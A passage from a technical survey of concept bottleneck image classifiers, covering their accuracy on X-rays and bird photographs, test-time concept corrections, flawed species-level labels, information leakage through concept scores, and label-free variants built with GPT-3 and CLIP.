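The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, where the joint model did slightly better than the standard one. On birds, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the standard model, and the models trained independently or sequentially each misidentified about 24%.

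The multitask model, a control that predicts the concepts alongside the label, was the most accurate on birds, with an error of 16.2%. Learning the concepts therefore helped the network recognize species, but predicting species from the concepts alone made it less accurate. A developer who chose a model by accuracy alone would pick the multitask model and lose the ability to correct its predictions by editing concepts.

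The standard model does not output concept scores, so to get the figure in the last column, Koh and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear model that predicts each concept from the network's internal features. The probe was wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even a perfect probe would show only that the network's features contained information about wing color. The network might not use that information to choose the species.

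Concepts can also reduce the number of images a model needs. With about a quarter of the X-rays, the sequential model did as well as the standard model with all of them. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for a simplified case, in which the image is a list of d normally distributed numbers and the k concepts and the label follow from it by linear formulas plus noise. They compare the two models' excess error, the error beyond what nobody could avoid. As the number of training examples grows,

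excess error of the independent bottleneck / excess error of the standard model ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² is the noise in the label and σ_C² the noise in the concepts. With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts, a label noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.11/1.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the limit rises to about a half. A short list of reliable concepts should help most, and the X-ray findings fit that description better than the bird attributes do.

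### Correcting concepts at test time

Koh and colleagues expected that experts would look at a model's concept scores, fix the wrong ones and get a better prediction. They call this test-time intervention. They simulated it by replacing predicted scores with the recorded labels, so no expert took part.

For X-rays, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with those whose correction had most improved predictions on a separate set of images. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports that a predictor given all ten true values has an error of 0.16. Most of the model's error therefore comes from g misreading the X-rays, rather than from how f combines the findings.

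Those recorded values may help slightly too much in predicting the grade, however. Radiologists assessed most of the findings only in patients whose arthritis had reached a certain grade in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. A zero for bone spurs can therefore mean either that a radiologist saw none or that nobody recorded them because the patient's grades were low. In the second case, the zero partly restates the grade.

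The training method affects how well corrections work. The independent model did slightly worse than the others before any corrections and better once all ten values were correct, as expected, since its f had learned from correct values. In a joint X-ray model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, corrections slightly increased the error. The concept penalty had been too weak to keep the scores close to the findings they were named after. Because f had learned to predict from those scores, replacing one with the true value made its predictions less accurate.

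High concept accuracy doesn't ensure that corrections will help either. When Koh and colleagues replaced f, a small neural network in the X-ray model, with a single weighted sum, accuracy before corrections stayed about the same, but corrections helped less. The researchers could not explain why.

Corrections to the bird models also reduced the error, though it took several to make much difference. The researchers corrected related attributes together, assuming that a person who looks at a wing would report its color rather than answer a separate question about each possible color. In the sequential and joint models, f takes raw scores with no fixed maximum, so no number is the obvious choice for "yes". Koh and colleagues represented "yes" with a value near the top of the range seen in training and "no" with one near the bottom. A joint model that passed probabilities to f responded better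 to corrections, but its error before any corrections was higher, at 0.224 compared with 0.199 for the joint model that passed raw scores.

A person has limited time, so the choice of which concepts to check matters. The 2020 bird experiment used a random order. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared this with several other ways of choosing. One simple rule starts with the concepts the model is least certain about. It ranks each concept by 1/|score − 0.5|, which is 20 for a score of 0.55 and about 2 for a score of 0.95. On birds, this rule halved the species error after 12 corrections, while random choice needed 43.

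Shin and colleagues also found that corrections can make species predictions much worse. When part of a bird isn't visible, researchers commonly enter zero for its attributes, a practice also described in the appendix to *Concept Bottleneck Models*. But f, which predicts the species from the attributes, treats a zero for "black wings" as evidence that the wings are not black. On photographs where the model had already predicted every concept correctly, entering these zeros raised the species error more than sevenfold.

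*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which editing concept scores raised accuracy on CUB from 76.5% to 83.2%. The edits fixed 61% of the model's errors but also made 10% of its correct predictions wrong. As a control, the researchers shuffled which concept names went with which scores, while keeping the number of edits per image the same. They conclude from the comparison that the gain depended on editing the scores with the right names.

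### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues tested whether a bottleneck makes a classifier less likely to rely on a bird's usual surroundings. They cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. In the training pictures, each species had its own type of scene, so all the robins might appear against the sky. They reassigned the scenes in the test pictures, so the robins might now stand on a grassy plain.

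The standard model misidentified 62.7% of the test birds. The joint and independent bottleneck models misidentified 48.2%, and the sequential model 49.6%. The bottleneck models probably did better because several species share each attribute. In training, the scene perfectly predicted a bird's species, but birds with black wings appeared against many kinds of scene, so the scene was a poor predictor of black wings.

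The bottleneck models still got nearly half the birds wrong. They also got about 7% of the concepts wrong, roughly twice the rate on ordinary photographs, which suggests that the concept predictor, g, had used the background for some of its scores. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use. If every black-winged species had lived by water, a "black wings" score could have depended on water as easily as a species prediction could.

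### Attribute labels that describe the species

Noisy labels weaken the bird results. A single online worker, not a bird expert, described the attributes in each CUB photograph, and different workers might call the same belly red or reddish-brown. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it, including any whose wings were out of view. They then dropped attributes found in fewer than ten species, which left 112 of the original 312. They acknowledge that the vote ignores hidden parts and differences in sex and age.

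With these labels, training rewards g for reporting the species' usual wing color, whether or not the photograph shows a wing. The test photographs are labeled the same way, so doing this also raises g's concept accuracy. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could identify the species, look up its attributes in a table and achieve perfect concept accuracy. Such a model would work much like the 2016 system, except that f would then turn the attributes back into a species.

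Saralajew and colleagues compared the species-level labels with what the workers had reported for each photograph. The two agreed about 82% of the time, and 84% when the worker was certain. So a model whose outputs exactly matched the workers' reports would have about 82% concept accuracy, far below the 97% of the 2020 models. Some of the disagreements are the workers' mistakes, but others are real differences between birds. In almost two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker reported an attribute that the species label marks as absent.

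Most black terns in CUB, for example, have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that a model trained on majority-vote labels predicts black underparts for these too, which helps it identify the species correctly. If someone corrects the score to white to match the photograph, the model may get the species wrong.

In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores depend on the picture or the species. They used an image generator to make 38,400 realistic pictures of birds, each with one attribute changed. For a blue jay with a yellow crown, a bottleneck model returned exactly the attributes of an ordinary blue jay, including the blue crown. Across all the pictures, the joint model reported the new attribute 34.3% of the time and the independent model 40.8%, whereas people identified it 94.0% of the time. Both models still reported the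 old attribute in almost half of the pictures. On ordinary CUB photographs, the same models had a concept accuracy of about 97%.

Some evidence suggests that the scores often come from the wrong part of the picture. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. In the few examples they showed, the maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. They warned that these mapping methods may not suit bottleneck models. Saralajew and colleagues avoided this problem by building a model that computes each score from one small patch of the image, so they could look up the patch. The patch was close to the right spot 80% of the time for concepts about the head, but only 18% of the time for concepts about the body. The model mostly scored bodies, wings and tails from patches on the head, which is the best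 clue to the species.

Labels for individual photographs solve only part of this problem. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the same model on the workers' original answers, the figure rose to 46% for body concepts but fell to 59% for head concepts. In tests by Bader and colleagues, bottleneck models trained on such answers did even worse at reporting a changed attribute, at 27.1% for the joint model and 32.8% for the independent one. Classifiers that received the workers' answers instead of the image identified the species of at most 37.5% of the birds. The bottleneck models identify far more, perhaps because they pick up shades and shapes that a yes-or-no answer leaves out, or because of leakage, in which a feature's score carries information about more than that feature.

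The species-level labels also make corrections to the bird model look more effective than they would be in practice. Each species has its own combination of the 112 attributes, so anyone who enters all the "true" values has in effect given the model the species. Shin and colleagues found that the error then falls to zero. With skin images that were labeled individually, about 29% of the diagnoses were still wrong after every concept had been corrected. The X-ray corrections do not have this flaw, because knees with the same grade can have different concept labels.

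A bottleneck model's species prediction still depends on its feature scores, even when it scores a hidden wing as black. But a reader who sees "black wings" will assume the model detected them in the photograph, when it may only have detected a kind of bird that usually has them. Researchers still use these labels, for instance in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026).

### When people make the corrections

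Real users correct fewer concepts than a simulation does, and they make mistakes. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave a bottleneck model to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology, each of whom diagnosed ten skin images. Seven of them edited concepts. Their edits mostly maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept scores, but did not generally improve the model's diagnoses. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice, and those who edited its concepts did not play significantly better than the others. Furby and colleagues suspect that the models weighted the concepts differently than people did, so fixing the ones people noticed often left the prediction unchanged.

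Bogani, Debole and colleagues found more benefit with a simpler model in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). They asked 342 people to tell two species of sparrow apart, some with help from a model that used six concepts and classified eight in ten birds correctly. People without help were right 73% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer reached 79%, those who also saw its concepts 82%, and those who could edit the concepts 83%. The groups who saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the answer.

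About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did so. The rest were 86% accurate, significantly more than people who saw only the answer, though people who choose to edit may also try harder. They changed 33% of the concepts the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. In a parallel study with fraudulent emails, where some concepts were vaguer, such as "time pressure", editing did not make people more accurate.

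For the sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six features were visible and checked every label by hand. They did this because the CUB labels may list features that the photograph doesn't show, such as a striped breast on a bird photographed from behind.

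## When feature scores carry more information than their names

Suppose a concept bottleneck model must distinguish two bird species that both have black wings. It gives every bird of species A a "black wings" score of 0.95 and every bird of species B a score of 0.85. The model prints "black wings" in both cases, but its label predictor, the function f that turns scores into a species, can use the difference in scores to separate them. Leakage is the term for this extra information in a score, beyond what the feature's name describes.

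The predictor might calculate 40 × (score − 0.9) and turn the result into a probability with the logistic formula. A score of 0.95 then gives species A a probability of 0.88, and a score of 0.85 gives it 0.12, so the model gets both species right. If a user sees that the wings of a species B bird are completely black and raises the score from 0.85 to 1, the probability of species A jumps to 0.98. The user entered a true value, but the edit erased the difference that the predictor relied on, so the model now predicts the wrong species.

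Joint training, which fits the scores and the label predictor together, rewards this kind of coding. A predictor that couldn't separate the two species would have to give each a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.69 per photograph under the usual logarithmic formula. With scores of 0.95 and 0.85, the penalty falls to 0.13. Lowering the score for species B from 0.95 to 0.85 adds only 0.11 to the concept penalty, so the total penalty falls even when λ, the weight on concept errors, is 1. When λ is 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, the increase is 0.001.

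### Measuring the extra information

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives formal definitions of two kinds of leakage. They use mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is 0 bits when A has no bearing on B, and 1 bit when A settles a question with two equally likely answers. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and Y the label. Task leakage means that the score carries more information about the label than the true concept does:

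I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Inter-concept leakage means that the score carries more information about some other concept j than the true concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

In the example, both species have black wings, so the true wing color gives 0 bits of information about the species. If the two species are equally common, the wing score gives 1 bit. If species A also has red eyes and species B has brown eyes, the wing score gives 1 bit about eye color too, and a user who corrects the score erases the information about the species and the eye color.

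Black wings often go with a black tail, so even a perfect wing score contains some information about the tail. Only information beyond this counts as leakage. Because scores can take any value in a range, researchers can only estimate how much information they contain or test for leakage indirectly.

### X-ray models with a single finding

Margeloiu and colleagues looked for leakage by making the bottleneck much too narrow. For each of the ten findings, they trained a model on the knee X-rays with that finding as the only concept and, for comparison, a predictor on the finding's true value. One finding doesn't determine the arthritis grade, so a model that used only the finding should do no better than this predictor.

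| Source of the prediction | Error with one finding (lowest to highest of ten) | Error with all ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

The joint models predicted the grade far more accurately than the true values of the findings allow. Predicting the grade from the true value of the tenth finding gave an error of 0.80, while using the joint model's score for that finding gave 0.44, about the same as an ordinary network with no concepts. The score, though named for one finding, must have carried most of what the network could work out about the grade. This happened even with a fairly strong concept penalty (λ = 1).

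The independent and sequential models stayed close to the true values because in both of them g learns its scores without being trained to predict the grade. The sequential models still exceeded the true value on nine of the ten findings, by 0.02 to 0.09, possibly because an intermediate score for a bone spur reflects how large or clear the spur is, which helps predict the grade even though nobody trained the score for that purpose. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that graded scores such as probabilities can let a label predictor use information about other concepts or about the label.

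Margeloiu and colleagues compared how much each attribute mattered to bird species predictions in different models. The sequential model's agreement with a predictor trained on the true attributes was 0.47, and the joint model's was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. They suggested that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that makes a model use its concepts as intended.

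### Limiting what a score can hold

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which rewards a score for containing enough information to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from containing more. On this view, the layer of scores doesn't restrict the information that passes through it. In the worst case, a score could encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly.

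Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, requires that once a concept's true value Cᵢ is known, the image X gives no further information about its score Ĉᵢ. Training therefore pushes the mutual information I(Ĉᵢ; X | Cᵢ) toward 0. For a yes-or-no concept, it does this by penalizing the squared distance between the raw score, before the logistic formula, and a fixed target of 3 for yes or −3 for no. The scores of 0.95 and 0.85 correspond to raw scores of 2.94 and 1.73, so species B incurs a penalty of 1.60 and species A almost none, and training brings the two scores closer together. The model also adds random noise to the raw scores, which blurs any small difference that remains. A user who wants to enter "yes" can enter 3, because the label predictor was trained on scores near 3.

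A blunter remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it. Researchers call these rounded scores hard concepts and the usual graded ones soft concepts. With hard concepts, both species in the example have a 1 for black wings, so the model has to distinguish them some other way. The model could still leak the species by reporting "no black wings" for every bird of species B, but it would then be wrong about the wings, and anyone who checked its concept accuracy could notice.

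Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how rounding concept scores affects accuracy. On the CUB birds, accuracy was 67.5% with soft (unrounded) concepts and 67.3% with hard (rounded) ones. It fell from 69.6% to 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. These losses are small, but the models had long concept lists, with 112 entries for CUB, 143 for CIFAR-10 and 892 for CIFAR-100, and CUB's species-level labels are enough to identify every species.

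Park's own model keeps hard concepts and makes up for the loss by learning which features tend to occur together. Without using the labels, it sorts images into groups that each have a typical combination of features. One group on CUB contained Brewer's blackbirds, rusty blackbirds, an American crow and several other birds, all uniformly black. The listed concepts hardly distinguish these species, so a leaky score would be especially useful for telling them apart. The model's accuracy was 72.4% on CUB, 71.5% on CIFAR-10 and 40.0% on CIFAR-100, each higher than with soft concepts. When a user corrects one concept, the model also updates its estimates of the others. After five corrections it identified 96.9% of the CUB birds, compared with 76.8% for the ordinary hard model, though the species-level labels exaggerate what real users could achieve.

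### Testing with shuffled, true and rounded concepts

The first of Park's two tests for leakage retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that a photograph of a truck may come with the concepts of an apple. The labels keep their overall statistics but are no longer related to the image or its category. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100. The hard model and Park's model both scored 1.0%. A label-free model, which gets its concept labels from a program instead of people, scored 65.3%. It had scored 64.8% with the correct labels, so its accuracy did not depend on what the concepts meant.

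The second test replaces the trained model's concept scores with true values, without retraining it. If the label predictor uses what the concepts mean, accuracy should rise. On CIFAR-10, the hard and label-free models had almost equal accuracy at first, 86.8% and 86.7%. After Park entered the true values of 50 randomly chosen concepts, the hard model's accuracy rose to 89.3% and the label-free model's fell to 77.8%.

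Neither test is conclusive alone. Shuffling shows how much a design can leak when its concepts are useless, but the same design may leak less when they are informative. Accuracy may also fall after correction for another reason, such as a combination of values that was absent from the label predictor's training data. The "true" values are also only loosely true, because the program CLIP, rather than people, produced the labels for both CIFAR collections.

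Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, avoided uncertain labels by generating their own pictures. Their benchmark shows cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents, assigned by a known rule based on body parts such as the mouth, ears and feet. The researchers could therefore give a model perfect concept labels or deliberately worse ones. When the labels came from CLIP, a label-free model classified 71.9% of the robots correctly. After the researchers corrected every concept, its accuracy was 53.6%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

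To find out why, they replaced the concept scores with the model's own rounded answers. In the bird example, 0.85 would become 1 because the model had already answered "yes". None of the answers changed, but accuracy fell by about as much as it had with the true values. The models had evidently relied on the exact numbers, and any edit destroyed that information. With accurate concept labels, every type of model gained more from true values than from its own rounded answers.

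Leakage alone is a poor measure of faithfulness, as the energy-based concept bottleneck model in the benchmark shows. This model turns the image into one list of features, which it uses both to detect the concepts and, until someone makes a correction, to predict the label. The uncorrected prediction doesn't go through the concept scores, so they don't need to carry any extra information. A leakage measure could therefore find almost no leakage in a model whose prediction doesn't depend on its concepts.

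### Lists that leave something out

A concept list is complete if the image contains no further information about the label once the concepts are known:

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists almost never meet this condition, because people have to pay for the labels and can't foresee every feature a future task will need. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model limited to the list will have trouble recognizing reptiles, however well it detects the other features.

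Skirzyński and colleagues created a gap like this in the robot benchmark. The rule depends on whether a robot has pointy or flat feet, but they replaced this concept with six foot shapes, the only ones in the training pictures. In the test pictures, 40% of the robots had other shapes, for which all six answers are "no". With every concept corrected, an ordinary bottleneck model classified 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the rest. With the original foot concept, the figures were 91% and 93%. Corrections could not supply the missing information because no concept on the list recorded whether the other shapes were pointy or flat.

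Some designs let extra information through so that the label predictor can make up for such gaps. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. From each image, it computes one list for "present" and one for "absent" and mixes them according to how likely the concept is. Correcting the concept selects one of the two lists. In the opening example, a corrected bird of species B would get the "black wings present" list computed from its own image. That list could still differ from the one for a bird of species A, in which case the correction would leave the leaked information intact.

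This didn't solve the problem with the robots' feet. A simple probe trained on robots with the new foot shapes was 99% accurate at predicting from the embeddings whether the feet were pointy. One trained on the familiar shapes was only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. The embeddings contained the missing fact, but in a form that a predictor trained on the familiar shapes couldn't reliably use. Even after perfect corrections to the incomplete list, none of the four concept-based designs beat an ordinary network, which was right 88% of the time.

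### The case for harmless leakage

Most researchers have treated leakage as a defect to remove, but Espinosa Zarlenga thinks they should control it instead. He argues that if the list of features is incomplete, a model without leakage will be too inaccurate to use, while a model with leakage can still explain part of its prediction and respond to corrections.

His main example is a bird classifier with only 22 of the 112 CUB concepts. He added 500 unnamed numbers, which the label predictor receives along with the 22 scores. Espinosa Zarlenga counts this side channel as a form of leakage. Unlike in the opening example, the "black wings" score may reflect only whether the wings are black, while the information that separates the two species is in numbers missing from the printout.

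He calls leakage benign if the model's internal numbers meet two conditions. For a model with a side channel Z, they are:

sufficiency: I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localization: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means all the concepts except i. Sufficiency means that the side channel contains all the information the image has about the label beyond the true concepts. Localization means that what a concept adds to the prediction is in its own score, where a user can edit it, and not in the side channel.

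To encourage both sufficiency and localization, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term, L_int, to the training loss. The model replaces all its concept scores with the true values, leaves the side channel unchanged and predicts the label again. L_int penalizes errors in this second prediction. He proves that, under idealized assumptions, minimizing L_int is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. He has no such proof for localization, but expects it to follow because networks tend to learn the simplest solution. If training keeps supplying the true wing color in one place, the simplest solution is to read wing color there and use the side channel for everything else.

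With this term, the classifier identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model that had only the 22 concepts. The two models' concept scores were about equally good. A bird with a given feature scored higher on it than a bird without the feature 93.7% of the time in one model and 93.9% in the other. The classifier also responded well when he corrected its concepts, whereas similar models trained without the term hardly improved.

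Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the two label predictors. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each predictor. The two lists shared 4.3 entries on average, even though one predictor could choose from 522 inputs and the other from 22. Two models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.5. Without L_int, the overlap with the concept-only model dropped to 2.0.

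This shows that the named concepts kept their roles, but it doesn't show how much the prediction depends on them. Hundreds of small weights on unnamed numbers can add up to more than five large ones. The 26-point gain in accuracy probably comes from the side channel. Debot and Marra's test for reliance on a side channel would measure the dependence more directly.

### Harm from partial corrections

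Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that his two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, because they describe the numbers a label predictor receives and not how it uses them. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), he, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues prove how badly corrections can go wrong.

Their proof constructs a tiny model. The label is Y = C + bU, where C is a listed concept, U is a missing concept, and b is greater than 1. C and U are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The side channel stores whether U differs from the model's score for C (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't), rather than U itself. The label predictor computes U by comparing the side channel with the score.

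Suppose b = 3 and both concepts are 1, so the label is 4. The model mistakenly scores C as 0. U differs from this score, so the side channel holds a 1. From the 0 and the 1, the predictor correctly computes that U is 1 and predicts 0 + 3 = 3, which is off by 1. A user then corrects C to 1. The side channel still holds a 1, so the predictor now computes that U is 0 and predicts 1 + 0 = 1, which is off by 3.

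If the model gets C wrong with probability p, the average squared error is p before the correction and b²p after it. With p = 0.1 and b = 3, it rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Localization holds exactly in this model, and the shortfall in sufficiency approaches zero as p does. Because b can be arbitrarily large, the correction can increase the error by any amount even when the conditions hold almost perfectly.

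In this construction, the corrections make the model's errors larger but don't change how often it is wrong. The harm has no limit because squared error, which measures it, has no upper bound. Training with L_int would also discourage this particular code, since the term penalizes errors that appear once the true values are in place. The proof shows that the two conditions don't rule out this behavior, but it doesn't show how often it occurs in trained models.

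Verghese and colleagues therefore ran experiments that separated two kinds of harm. Predictions may get worse when users correct every concept, or when they correct only some. The second kind matters more in practice, because few users will check 50 concepts. L_int addresses only the first, since it always replaces all the scores. A model that predicts well when every value is true may still predict badly when a corrected wing color is combined with an uncorrected tail color that never occurs with it.

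They started with artificial data in which the label depended on five listed concepts and between 2 and 15 hidden ones. They then tried all 120 orders in which a user could correct the five listed concepts. When training included no special term, 84% of the orders were harmful. Corrections did harm more often when the label depended more on hidden concepts.

On CUB, they drew 80 different lists of 50 attributes and tested each model with the same 512 random orders of correction. Correcting all 50 attributes had previously raised the average prediction penalty by 0.0198, but with L_int it lowered the penalty by 0.0019. In 91.2% of the orders, however, the penalty rose above its starting level at some point.

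Their remedy is a further term that penalizes any step for the worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, penalty after one more correction − penalty before it)

During training, they correct a random set of concepts and then one more, and the term is positive only if the extra correction does harm. The term adjusts the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept scores, so training can't reduce it by making the scores less accurate. With both terms, the share of orders with a harmful point fell from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the average worst rise in the penalty fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%, but the concept scores were slightly less accurate than in models trained without either term.

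An order counts as harmful here even if the penalty rises only slightly, so the remaining 51.4% sounds worse than it is. But the benefits are just as small, and a fall of 0.0019 after 50 correct answers would hardly justify the user's effort. L_mono doesn't help, because it is also zero for a model that ignores its concepts completely, where corrections have no effect. A fair test would report how much corrections improve the predictions as well as how rarely they worsen them.

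The two papers agree that a model with an incomplete concept list needs extra information, and that L_int makes full corrections safer. They differ on when to call leakage benign. Espinosa Zarlenga's training term checks the model with every concept corrected, while Verghese and colleagues want to judge the model on every set of corrections a user might make. They sample these sets at random in training, although a doctor would start with the findings that seemed most relevant or most doubtful, and they leave the effect of such choices to future work. Almudévar and colleagues would still object to any score that contains information beyond its concept. A side channel could meet that objection by keeping the extra information out of the scores, but the user would still have no names for the 500 numbers that help determine the species.

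## Image classifiers whose feature lists are written by a language model

For the bird and X-ray models, people had to label every feature in every training image. Online workers gave almost 3.7 million answers for CUB alone. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, and a list of features that covers them can run to 4,500 entries. Labeling every feature in every image by hand would take nearly six billion answers. Someone also has to write the list, which for many tasks requires an expert.

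Label-free concept bottleneck models give both jobs to other AI models. A language model lists features for each category, such as "floppy ears" for a dog. An image-text model scores how well each phrase fits each image, and a linear layer, which only computes weighted sums, turns the scores into a category. (The name refers to concept labels. Most of these models still learn from images that people have sorted into categories.)

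The image-text model is usually CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and another turns text into a list of the same length. Training makes the lists for an image and its caption similar. The CLIP score is the dot product of the two lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. If a photograph of a dog has the list (0.6, 0.8) and "floppy ears" has (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. If "steering wheel" has (0.8, −0.6), its score with the same photograph is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

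### Label-Free CBM and LaBo

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) converted an existing image classifier into a bottleneck model. They asked the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features of each category, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. A program then deleted phrases too close to a category's name, so that the model could not explain "cat" with "a cat". It also deleted long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases that CLIP did not match strongly to any training images.

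The next step adds a concept layer, which computes one score per phrase from the classifier's features. Training adjusts this layer until each score rises and falls across the training images with CLIP's score for the same phrase. Finally, a linear layer learns to predict the category from the scores. A penalty sets most of the linear layer's weights to 0, leaving each category with 25 to 35 nonzero weights, few enough for a person to read.

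| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB birds | Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 88.8% | 70.1% | 76.7% | 48.6% | 76.1% |
| Original features, few weights | 83.0% | 58.3% | 76.0% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| Label-Free CBM | 86.4% | 65.1% | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |

The concept model is 2 to 5 points less accurate than the original classifier. On three of the five datasets, it is more accurate than a model that applies equally few weights to the original, unnamed features.

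Oikarinen and colleagues also had online workers rate all 4,505 concept scores in the ImageNet model. For each score, three workers saw the ten highest-scoring images and rated how well the concept phrase described them. The average rating was 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for ordinary neurons that a program had named. About 76% of the ratings for the concept model were "agree" or better. This is encouraging, but the workers saw only the top ten of 50,000 images for each score, so a "floppy ears" score could be rated highly and still be wrong about most dogs.

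In a second test, workers compared explanations that each listed five phrases. About 65% of the answers favored the concept model over the original classifier with neurons named by a program. Workers showed little preference between the concept model and a version that kept all its weights, even though the top five phrases often accounted for 60% to 70% of a decision in the concept model and only a few percent in the other version. Readers evidently can't tell from a short list how much of the decision it leaves out.

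*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes LaBo, which uses CLIP's scores directly instead of training a concept layer. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each category, and a smaller language model cuts them into short phrases. For each category, LaBo then selects 50 phrases that differ from one another and fit the category's images better than other categories' images. The final layer starts with larger weights between a category and the phrases selected for it, and a formula keeps all the layer's weights positive.

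LaBo averaged 85.7% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier that used CLIP's image features without any phrases. With only one training image per category, LaBo was more accurate (63.4% compared with 51.7%), because GPT-3's descriptions of what things look like made up for some of the missing images.

The human ratings were much less favorable. For each of the phrases with the largest weights, people saw ten images of the category (eight for one dataset) and picked those that the phrase described. They picked 24.0% on average. When shown the images that CLIP had ranked highest for the phrase, they picked only 14.1%. Some of the images were too small to see clearly, but some phrases also didn't fit the category or described something that a photograph cannot show. The top three phrases for "horse" on CIFAR-10 included "large bed in the back for carrying cargo",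 and one phrase for the Barberton daisy was about its being named after a city.

Yang and colleagues also tried phrases from Wikipedia and from WordNet, a database of word meanings. With one training image per category, GPT-3's phrases gave the best accuracy on ImageNet, at 51.1% against 48.8% and 49.4% for the other two sources. With all the training images, the choice of phrases made almost no difference to accuracy. The three sources gave 84.0%, 84.1% and 83.9%, and the classifier without phrases also scored 83.9%.

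Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) still follow the same steps in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*. They have GPT-4 list features for both broad categories such as "dog" and narrow ones such as "border collie", then train two concept layers to match CLIP's scores.

### What a CLIP score responds to

A label-free model's scores can be no better than the image-text model that supplies them. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether CLIP's score for a part depends on the part being visible. It compares images of a category that usually has the part, some showing it and some not, with images of a category that never has it.

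| Images | Part visible | Part not visible | Category without the part | Share of comparisons in which images without the part scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |

CLIP's scores mainly reflected whether the image showed a kind of object that usually has the part. On birds, the scores predicted whether the part was visible no better than chance. CUB's species-level labels have a similar problem, but there it came from a deliberate decision to assign a species' typical features to every photograph of that species.

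Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared concept accuracy on birds, using all 312 attributes. A bottleneck model trained on human labels reached 71.6%, and two models that relied on CLIP reached 45.6% and 60.5%. (The 97% for the 2020 models came from the shorter list of species-level labels, so it isn't comparable.)

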